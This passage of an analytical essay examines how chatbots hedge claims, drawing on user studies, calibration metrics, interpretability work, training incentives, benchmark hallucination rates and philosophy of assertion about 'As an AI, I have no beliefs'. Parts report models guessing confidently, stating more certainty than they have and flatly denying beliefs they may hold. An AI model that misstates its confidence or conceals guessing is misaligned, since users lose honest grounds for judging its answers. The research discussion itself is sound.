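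Elin McCready disagrees about the sentence without "I think". She argues that hearers notice the speaker claiming something while leaving open that it is false, and so charitably interpret the speaker as hedging. Van Elswyk answers that he has found no informants who accept the sentence. That is weak evidence, and people do say things like "I could be wrong, but the shop shuts at five." A survey like the ones on Moorean sentences could settle whether most people hear the two parts as conflicting.

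The chatbot's reply about the architect avoids the problem on either view. "I think so" already expresses a weaker position on the claim, and "but I'm not certain" only makes that explicit.

The hedge can also follow in a separate sentence, as in "It opened in 1973. I'm not certain, though." The chatbot makes the full-strength claim and then retreats from it, as Unger's speakers do when someone asks how they know. The student gets a weakened assertion only if they read the second sentence before copying the date.

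### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment on how readers respond to a language model's hedges. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

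One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but I would guess...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

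| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and answered correctly more often than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw hedged answers still did much worse than people who never saw the AI's answers.

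This is weaker evidence for first-person wording than it looks, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The impersonal group also agreed with hedged answers much less often than with unhedged ones (70.9 against 84.7 percent), a larger gap than in the first-person group (73.4 against 79.5 percent). Some first-person hedges also contained "I would guess", while the impersonal ones always had "it seems like". A guess is a weak claim, so the word "guess" may have had more effect than the word "I".

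People's explanations of the hedges fit Benton and van Elswyk's two groups fairly well. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7 percent attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4 percent of those who saw impersonal ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question. A few participants suspected that the system was hedging to avoid liability, which would make the hedge closer to a disclaimer.

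Since the hedges were random, they also made people less likely to accept right answers. In the impersonal group, when the AI was right, people answered correctly 94.8 percent of the time without a hedge and 83.1 percent with one. When it was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 percent. These effects roughly cancel if half of the AI's answers are wrong. But if readers responded in the same way to the model that gets 90 of its 100 answers right, hedging every answer would lower their accuracy from about 89 to about 80 percent.

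In 2025, UC Irvine also announced a study in which uncertainty phrasing helped users judge how accurate a model's answers were. All these findings come from controlled settings. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users write next, but usually not what they believe or decide. The experiments also measured reliance, not blame, so they don't test the responsibility–position link. To test it, researchers would have to tell participants that a hedged answer was false and ask how responsible they hold the chatbot or its maker.

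### Hedging only part of an answer

A hedge should help most when it falls only on the claims that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task that people did with an AI system. In one condition, hedges appeared on exactly the turns where the system was wrong. People accepted 34 percent of these turns, compared with 59 percent without the hedges. Their acceptance of correct turns, which had no hedges in either case, fell only slightly, from 79 to 74 percent.

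People rated the system's confidence 50 points lower on the hedged turns, but their estimates of whether it was correct fell by only 17 points. So they distinguished between how sure the system seemed and how likely it was to be right, rather than treating the hedge simply as a report that the claim was probably false.

In another condition, the system used its own measure of uncertainty to decide where to hedge, and 69 percent of the turns it hedged were wrong. Acceptance dropped from 87 to 49 percent when it hedged a correct turn, and rose slightly, from 56 to 62 percent, when it failed to hedge a wrong one. The differences in this condition were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence of what badly placed hedges do.

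*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared doubts about a whole answer with doubts about its parts. The study's 192 participants answered eight medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red highlighting on individual words, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

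Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0 percent of the time compared with 67.4 percent for people who were shown no uncertainty. Scores for each step didn't change how often people agreed, but they made people check less. People who saw the scores searched the web on 24.7 percent of questions, compared with 34.2 percent in the group without scores, and clicked fewer links. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

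Scores and colours aren't hedges. The researchers also calculated the uncertainty differently for each display, so placement may not explain all of the differences. Highlighting may have had its effect because readers took the unmarked words to be safe. Van Elswyk's theory would predict something similar for verbal hedges, because the unhedged claims around a hedged one still signal knowledge.

One participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment described reading answers this way, checking the links when the AI seemed unsure and otherwise assuming it was mostly right. A student who did the same with the original Opera House answer would look up the architect, because of the "I think", and copy down 1973 without checking it.

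## Whether a model's hedges follow its uncertainty

A student who looks up only the claims marked "I think" is relying on the chatbot to use those words where it is less sure. If the chatbot instead ends every answer with "I'm fairly confident" or "Please verify this", the same words follow both the correct date of the Opera House and a date that the chatbot made up.

A hedge can weaken a claim only if the speaker uses it for some claims and not others. To weaken a claim is to present it as less reliable than the same speaker's flat statements, and a speaker who hedges every claim makes no flat statements to compare it with.

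### Eighty right answers and twenty wrong ones

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 80 are right. It might hedge by habit, on 95 percent of both the right and the wrong answers. Or it might hedge selectively, on 20 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones.

| | By habit | Selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge | 76 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
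| Chance that a hedged answer is right | 76/95 = 80% | 16/28 ≈ 57% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is right | 4/5 = 80% | 64/72 ≈ 89% |

The habitual hedge leaves the chance at 80 percent whether it is there or not. The selective hedge lowers it to 57 percent, and its absence raises it to 89 percent. The calculation is easier to see with odds:

odds of truth given a hedge = odds before × (hedge rate on right answers ÷ hedge rate on wrong answers)

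The odds that an answer is right start at 80 to 20, or 4. If the model hedges by habit, a hedge multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, and leaves them unchanged. If it hedges selectively, a hedge multiplies them by 0.2/0.6, which gives 4/3, or a 57 percent chance that the answer is right. Only the ratio matters, so hedges from a model that hedged 5 percent of both its right and wrong answers would be as uninformative as those from one that hedged 95 percent of both.

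This assumes that the reader already knows the model is right 80 percent of the time. A new user who thought chatbots never made mistakes would learn something from the habitual hedge, but only about the chatbot in general. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) likewise argues that uniform hedging can match a model's overall error rate and still give no information about any single answer.

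### Weakening by convention

One objection is that words keep their usual meaning whatever caused the speaker to use them. If an architect's office stamps "DRAFT" on every drawing it sends out, a builder who pours concrete from one of them still can't blame the office for a misplaced wall. Likewise, "I think" expresses a weaker commitment because of what it means in English, even if the speaker says it out of habit.

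In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people agreed less often with hedged answers, even though the hedges were random. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program trained to predict whether a language model's answer is right. Words such as "maybe" make human readers judge an answer as less confident, but they had little effect on the program. Removing all of them hardly changed how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and adding them made it only slightly worse. The program had learned from the model's record of right and wrong answers, whereas people interpret hedges using their knowledge of English.

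But the convention depends on most speakers hedging selectively. Letter writers once routinely signed themselves "your obedient servant", and readers didn't take the phrase literally. If hedges became equally routine, readers would learn to skip them, and regular users of a chatbot may do so long before new ones.

The argument from variation is therefore right that a habitual hedge gives the student no reason to doubt this date more than any other, but it is wrong about responsibility, because the hedge can still reduce what the chatbot vouches for. "I'm fairly confident that it opened in 1973" is a weakened assertion to a new user, but works more like a disclaimer to someone who knows that every answer includes "I'm fairly confident".

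"I'm fairly confident" describes how sure the chatbot is, so it can be false. "Please verify this" is closer to a disclaimer because it only gives advice.

### Hedges and mistakes in real answers

Real models fall between the two patterns in the example. *Wrong with Confidence* found hedges on about a quarter of wrong answers and a ninth of right ones. Hedged answers were right 36 percent of the time and unhedged answers about 60 percent. A hedge was therefore a reason for more doubt, but about 40 percent of unhedged answers were also wrong, so the lack of a hedge was not much reason to trust an answer.

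A common measure of such signals is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The selective hedges in the example have an AUROC of 0.70, while *Wrong with Confidence* measured 0.56 for five open-weight models. The paper's scoring may understate how much the models hedged, because it put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement.

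The study also included questions with a crucial piece missing. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged 27 percent of their wrong guesses, compared with 22 percent of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mentioned the missing information or said what they had assumed in only 27 of the 471 guesses, though a person who had to guess would normally do so.

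*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows that hedges can follow a model's uncertainty more closely. It tested a system for answering questions where a model's knowledge may conflict with a retrieved document, and grouped the answers by wording.

| Wording | Right answers, Qwen | Right answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No hedge or confidence word | 58.7% | 61.1% |
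| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

Both models were less accurate at each lower level of stated certainty. But the Qwen version used none of the words for these levels in 67 percent of its answers, and those answers were right much less often than the ones it called confident. A reader who treated every unhedged answer as certain would have accepted many wrong answers.

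### Being unsure and being wrong

A model's hedges can match its uncertainty without showing where it is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong year every time someone asks, it is not unsure of its answer. Yona and colleagues call hedging *faithful* if it matches how sure the model is, whether or not the model is right.

To measure how sure a model is, researchers usually ask it the same question many times:

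confidence in a claim = 1 − share of new answers that contradict it

Suppose the chatbot says that the architect left in 1966. If 15 of 20 new answers to the same question agree and five give other years, the chatbot's confidence in the claim is 0.75.

The researchers then score each claim's wording for *decisiveness*, which is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, going only by how the answer puts it. Another language model usually assigns this score. If "I think he left in 1966" gets 0.65, the gap between wording and confidence is 0.10. A response's faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap over all its claims.

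A model that was sure of nearly everything and never hedged would score high without any skill at hedging. Researchers therefore often use a version of the score called cMFG, which groups claims by confidence and weights each group equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, because the gap between how firmly it states a claim and how confident it is runs from 0 for its surest claims to 1 for its least sure. Yona and colleagues put current leading models between 0.5 and 0.7.

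They also describe 0.5 as the score of any model whose wording is independent of its confidence, but some such models score higher. Suppose a model puts the same hedge on everything, and readers take it to mean a 50 percent chance. If the model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap between its confidence and that reading averages 0.25, so the model scores 0.75, which is higher than the leading models score. A good score is therefore convincing only if the wording also becomes more certain as confidence rises.

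The number for decisiveness is rough. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence various phrases express. English speakers gave ranges about 23 points wide on average. Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

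Models may use hedges consistently but in a different sense from people. A model might write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9, and a reader who knew this could still infer the model's confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. For each model and hedge, they averaged the model's measured confidence in the sentences that contained the hedge, and checked whether this average predicted its confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

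The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within one set of questions, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across different sets. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so the hedge a model used was a weak indicator of how sure it was.

Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader could learn much more from whether that model hedged than from whether it wrote "probably" or "perhaps".

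### What controls the hedges inside a model

Other researchers look for uncertainty in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often find that some property of the text corresponds to a single direction, a particular pattern of change across many of these numbers.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to hedging. They computed it by subtracting the activations for questions the model answered firmly from those for questions it answered with doubt. Adding this direction to the activations made the model's answers sound less certain, and subtracting it did the opposite.

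Doubt in the models' wording was only loosely correlated with how much their answers varied when Ji and colleagues repeated the question, averaging 0.34 for a Llama model and 0.28 for a Mistral model. The researchers then adjusted the direction to match the measured uncertainty, which raised the correlations to 0.55 and 0.60. Confident false answers fell from 32 to 22 percent for Llama and from 47 to 29 percent for Mistral. Some of this improvement came from answering fewer questions, since Mistral's refusals rose from 8 to 21 percent.

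Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied how a small model, Qwen3-4B, comes to use the word "might". In their stories, an object is in one of three boxes, and the clues rule out either two boxes or only one. When they rule out only one, the model should say the object *might* be in a particular box. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of these cases. When it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5 instead, it wrongly chose 5 in 80 percent of them.

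The researchers found that the model expressed certainty by default and that a small group of internal features overrode this. Suppressing 20 of these features stopped the model from expressing uncertainty, even where it had done so correctly. Suppressing the 20 main certainty features changed nothing. Boosting the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers but only one of 241 overconfident scores. However, the doubt in these stories comes from the clues, and a model may handle doubts about its own memory differently.

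When models state their confidence as a number, the problem seems to be partly that they don't use information they have. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads activations, to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the percentage confidence it would state. Both worked reasonably well, but they relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the two directions became opposed.

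*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a weaker signal of correctness in a model's activations. Just before Gemma 3 27B answered, its activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. They predicted its confidence better than its correctness, and its decisions to abstain followed that confidence. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if the second result is typical, even a model with perfectly faithful hedges would give many wrong answers without hedging.

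### What training rewards

Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and declining scores none, so guessing is always at least as good. *Wrong with Confidence* cites an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, that such scoring encourages models to make things up. The scoring also gives models no reason to hedge, because "I think it was 1973" gets the same score as "It was 1973."

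Training on people's preferences may discourage a model from hedging. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often have raters compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters favour fluent, complete answers over admissions of doubt, so models learn to sound as if they know. This is plausible, but DeVilling doesn't test it with new data.

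Terranova and colleagues found more mixed results when they compared models before and after training to follow instructions. After training, the models' internal probabilities for their answers matched their accuracy less well, but their hedges and stated percentages matched it better. The improvement may be partly because a model that can't follow instructions is also bad at saying how sure it is when asked.

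Developers could reward honest confidence directly, for example with the Brier score. This penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right but its stated confidence is 100 percent, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. A stated confidence of 60 percent gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

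In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model mainly for stating confidence that matched its own consistency. The model wrote a confidence score for each sentence, and the researchers compared these scores with its confidence under repeated sampling. Responses with well-matched scores received higher rewards, and the best of them received a bonus if the model had correctly predicted how good the match would be. Another language model then replaced the scores with suitable hedges.

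Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on a refined version of cMFG from 0.54 to 0.83, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.60 to 0.82, without reducing accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. The trained models' stated confidence also matched their measured confidence well at every level, which a model that used the same hedge for everything could not achieve.

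### What developers ask for

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages habitual hedging because it places a hedged right answer below a confident one.

When a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the last, not just on their order. Suppose a confident right answer scores 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. If the chance of being right is p, a confident answer scores 4p − 2 on average and a hedged one scores 2p − 1. Above 50 percent the confident answer is best, and below 50 percent it is best not to answer, so hedging is never better than both alternatives. If a confident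 wrong answer loses 6 points instead, a confident answer scores 8p − 6 on average, and hedging is best between 50 and about 83 percent.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a standard close to faithfulness. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A chatbot that added "I'm fairly confident" to every answer would break this rule by overstating its confidence in some answers and understating it in others. The constitution also counts unnecessary caveats as a fault.

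### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and ignores refusals (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*). A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so it helps only if p is above one half.

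The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". This is how often a model gives a wrong answer, out of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort. In November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent at high effort.

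A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. A model that declined every question would score zero, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent. A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of questions correctly at its highest setting, and at that accuracy a rate of 50 percent would mean about 10 wrong answers per 100 questions.

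When models decline to answer doubtful questions, they also withhold right answers, because they can't reliably tell which of their answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25 percent error rate and a confidence signal of typical quality (AUROC 0.71). To cut its errors to 5 percent of all questions by declining the doubtful ones, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. They therefore recommend hedging, since a student can check a doubtful date but can't do anything with a refusal. The hallucination rate measures how often models guess, so it doesn't show whether they say they are guessing.

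## "As an AI, I have no beliefs": denying any opinion while giving an answer

Suppose the student asks whether the chatbot really believes the date, and it replies, "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, and as an AI I have no beliefs." Something with no beliefs at all doesn't believe that the Opera House opened in 1973. The reply therefore implies "It opened in 1973, but I don't believe that it did," which is the belief form of Moore's sentence. With B for "the speaker believes that":

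p and the speaker has no beliefs → p and not-Bp

The chatbot's version is worse than Moore's in one respect. "I don't believe that it's raining" is a problem only when the speaker also claims that it is raining, but "I have no beliefs" breaks the belief norm even when it doesn't accompany an answer. A speaker who followed the norm in asserting it would believe it, and so would have at least one belief.

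Even so, most readers probably find the reply less absurd than they would the same words from a librarian. In the experiments described earlier, people ranked ChatGPT's Moorean sentences the same way they ranked a person's, but each of those sentences denied only one belief, whereas this reply denies having any.

Part of the difference may lie in the word "beliefs", which can mean religious or political convictions. Someone who tells a missionary "I have no beliefs" isn't denying that they believe it is Tuesday. If the chatbot means only that it has no such convictions, it hasn't denied having a belief about the date, and the reply isn't Moorean. But its stated reason, that it is an AI, seems to apply to beliefs of every kind.

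### Chatbots that deny having beliefs

Such denials are easy to find in older systems. *Ontologies in Design* (2025) quotes Microsoft's Copilot describing its responses as free of "personal beliefs or opinions", and GPT-4 describing language models as imitating human writing without holding personal beliefs.

More recent examples come from Opper, a website that puts multiple-choice questions to several models at once. In Opper's *あなたには自我がありますか?* ("Do you have a self?"), all 34 replies were "No". Most gave a lack of consciousness or subjective experience as the reason, but Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 also denied having beliefs. These three replies have the form of Moore's sentence, with "I have no self" in place of the date. Claude Opus 4 wrote that when it says it "feels" or "thinks" something, it is only imitating how people talk. If so, "I think the architect had left" doesn't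 report even a weak opinion.

GPT-5.4 came close to the pattern on a question about the world. In Opper's *should you trust God?*, it wrote that it does not hold "personal religious beliefs" and then chose the option "I do not believe in existence of God". People usually say "I don't believe in God" to mean that they think there is no God, which is an opinion about religion. Taken literally, though, the option is consistent with the denial, since something with no religious beliefs doesn't believe that God exists. In Opper's *Does god exist*, the same model answered "No", citing a lack of reliable evidence, and didn't deny having beliefs.

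The wording of the question also mattered in a much larger test. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model had to choose a writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, write the piece, and then answer a survey about what writing it had been like.

| Model | Denied having preferences when choosing | Denied having experiences in the survey |
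|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 models | 82–95% | 82–95% |

Most models made denials less often than these, with 84 of the 115 doing so in no more than a quarter of conversations at either stage. Preferences and experiences aren't beliefs, so this is only indirect evidence about the chatbot's reply. DeTure's test dates from March 2026, and Opper's poll about selfhood didn't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. Some models that people were using in 2026 therefore still had the habit, but neither source shows whether the newest ones do.

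Some chatbots express uncertainty instead. The essay *claude and performative uncertainty* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude as its example in discussing how models are trained to profess uncertainty about their inner experience. Applied to beliefs, this training would produce answers like "It opened in 1973, but I don't know whether I believe anything." That resembles a dubious assertion more than Moore's sentence, because the speaker leaves open whether they have the belief.

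The denials may also be false. Williams and Bayne cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in the activations of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activations along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. States like these function in some ways like beliefs. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) used classifiers meant to detect a model's underlying beliefs and found no clear evidence that models are untruthful when they deny being sentient. That result can't support "I have no beliefs", because the method assumes that there are beliefs to detect.

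### What a missing belief tells the student

If a librarian gave the student a date and added "but I don't believe it", the student would wonder what was wrong with the date. Librarians have beliefs about such things, so there is probably a reason this one doesn't. The librarian may even mean that the date is false, a reading that Zheng and colleagues treat as a separate form of Moorean sentence. A chatbot with no beliefs can't think the date is false. It doesn't believe its right answers either, so its lack of belief is no evidence against 1973.

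This difference would matter under some proposed norms of assertion. On Manuel García-Carpintero's version, people must assert p only if doing so puts their audience in a position to know p. *P, but you don't know that P* (Willard-Kyle 2021) explains how such a norm might handle Moore's sentence. If hearing "I don't believe it" prevents the audience from knowing p, the speaker can't properly say both. The disclaimer does seem to prevent knowledge when it comes from the librarian, but people can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no beliefs. If a chatbot is more like the thermometer in this respect, its statement of the date satisfies the norm.

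Willard-Kyle rejects these norms. A speaker can properly tell a friend, "Global warming is really happening, even though you don't believe it." The friend can't know that both halves are true, since knowing the first would make the second false. But a hearer can still learn more from one speaker's lack of belief than from another's, whatever the norm of assertion is.

The word "I" may matter too. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots use first-person pronouns because their training data is full of them, and that echoing other people's first-person language doesn't produce first-person beliefs. In Opper's poll, GPT-5.2 similarly described its "I" as an expression for natural conversation. Perhaps readers take the denial as a label reading "This system has no beliefs". Such a label can appear next to a date without absurdity, because whoever wrote the label need not be vouching for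 the date.

The four tests have mixed results for the denial. The chatbot still gives the date, so it hasn't retracted it. Like a disclaimer, the denial is the same whatever the claim, but it conflicts with "indeed, I know that it opened in 1973" if knowledge requires belief. The remaining question is who is answerable if the date is wrong, and philosophers' explanations of chatbot speech differ on this.

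### The teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

The chatbot may be relaying good grounds for a claim it doesn't believe. Lackey (2007) argued in *Norms of Assertion* that people can properly do this. Her example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches primary school. Stella believes in creationism but admits that her belief rests on faith and goes against overwhelming scientific evidence. She thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports, so she tells her class, "Modern day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus."

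Lackey calls this a *selfless assertion*. The speaker doesn't believe p, for reasons unrelated to evidence, but asserts it because they are aware that the evidence strongly supports it. Lackey's norm, a version of the justification norm, permits this because it requires only that p be reasonable for the speaker to believe. If the chatbot is like Stella, it is responsible for having good grounds for its answer, and its denial of belief is a disclaimer about its own state of mind.

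Ivan Milić thinks that Stella asserts something weaker, that *according to the best available evidence* humans evolved from Homo erectus. She believes and knows that, so she doesn't break the knowledge norm. On this reading, the chatbot's reply is also a weakened assertion, and its denial shows that the date comes from the evidence and not from the chatbot. Gaszczyk (2019), in *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?*, objects that hearers normally take an unhedged sentence at full strength, and that they can't tell from Stella's words which hedge to supply. Similarly, the chatbot's denial may suggest a hedge, but the student can't tell from it which sources the date came from or how good they are.

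Stella also keeps her disbelief to herself. Milić thinks she could add that she personally prefers another theory, while Gaszczyk thinks this would badly confuse her pupils. Another of Lackey's examples supports Gaszczyk's point more strongly. Sebastian, a paediatrician, has lost his trust in vaccines through grief over his daughter's autism, but he still tells worried parents that vaccines and autism are unconnected. If he added "but I don't believe that", the parents would probably leave more worried than when they arrived. So even if selfless assertions are proper, it doesn't follow that speakers may say they don't believe them.

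A more basic difficulty is that Stella has other beliefs, including that the evidence supports evolution and that she ought to teach what it supports. Without them she would only be reciting, like an actor playing a teacher. A chatbot with no beliefs couldn't be aware that its sources support 1973, unless awareness doesn't require belief. Lackey's case therefore fits a chatbot that says "I don't believe this" better than one that says "I have no beliefs".

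### The company as the speaker

Nickel's comparison with the father and daughter suggests that the company asserts things through the chatbot. If so, the two halves of the reply have different speakers. The company claims that the Opera House opened in 1973, and "I" refers to the system that delivers the claim. Similarly, a hotel receptionist can say "The soup contains nuts, but I'm only passing on what the chef told me" without absurdity, because the chef is responsible for the claim. The company would be responsible for the claim about the date in the same way, and the chatbot's denial of belief would be a disclaimer.

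This works best where an organisation has agreed in advance to stand behind whatever a system writes. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. If one of the notices ended "As an AI, I have no beliefs", the driver would still owe the money. But companies don't normally endorse every answer from a general-purpose chatbot, and perhaps nobody at the company has ever considered when the Opera House opened.

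According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn raise a problem that applies even to the police department. Someone who only reads out a script isn't making the assertion. A representative who is free to choose the words does make assertions, but about what the principal thinks. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it looks more like a representative. But representatives need beliefs about the principal's position, and people can blame them for getting it wrong. "The company's position is that it opened in 1973, and I have no beliefs about the company's position" is another Moorean sentence.

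Löhr adds that speech creates commitments to particular people in a conversation. The student asked the chatbot, and the company took no part in the exchange, so it isn't obvious that the student can demand reasons from the company as they could from a human speaker.

The proxy account is more convincing when the user is the principal. If the student pastes the chatbot's sentence about 1973 into an essay, the student asserts it, and would leave out the part about being an AI.

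### A game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. Many theories of meaning require speakers to have communicative intentions, follow conventions or stand in the right causal relation to the world, and chatbots seem to fail these requirements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the version of this argument based on intentions.

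Mallory explains how people still learn things from chatbots by comparing chatbots to props in a game. If someone says Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the hearer imagines Italy as a boot and learns where a real town is. Similarly, chatbot users imagine a character who tells them things, and the character's lines can be a good guide to the facts. Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and he thought such programs could induce delusions. Mallory thinks she could have been imagining a therapist without believing there was one.

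On this account, "As an AI, I have no beliefs" is a disclaimer, like an actor's remark that they aren't really a doctor. It reminds the student that the speaker is a character and that nobody has vouched for the date. The student can still use the date, just as a traveller can use Italy's resemblance to a boot to find Crotone.

But actors can step out of a role because they can also speak for themselves. If everything the chatbot produces is literally meaningless, so is its denial, which is then just another of the character's lines. A character who gives a date and then denies believing anything is as puzzling as a person who does the same. Mallory could reply that the character is a machine, and that audiences accept odd remarks from machines in films. Even if that is true, our ideas about machines then explain why the chatbot's answer sounds acceptable, and the make-believe adds little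 to the explanation.

Users also don't always treat the answers as part of a game. In October 2026, after xAI's Grok called Jesus the Son of God at a user's request, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against treating AI as a religious authority, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026). The warning makes sense only if some people might take such answers seriously. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded and denies only that this is the norm.

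### Speakers with nothing to lose

Butlin and Viebahn don't need make-believe to conclude that chatbots fail to assert things. They require an asserter to produce outputs that have the function of describing the world, which they think some fine-tuned models do, and to be open to sanction by the people it deals with. Williams and Bayne set out three conditions for the second requirement:

- The people it deals with keep track of its credibility.
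- It is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for it.

Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to this. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third condition, that losing credibility is bad for the system. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but a bad reputation doesn't harm it, and it doesn't seem to assert anything. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it.

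If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the chatbot's reply contains no assertion, and the norms of assertion don't apply to it. Like Robin, who read a sentence from a worksheet, the chatbot produced a sentence without asserting it. Its denial of belief can't retract or weaken a commitment, because it never made one, so the denial can only be a disclaimer. The denial also gives the wrong reason for caution, because on their view a system that had beliefs but didn't care about its reputation still wouldn't assert anything. "As an AI, I lose nothing if this is wrong" would give the student a better explanation of why the reply isn't an assertion.

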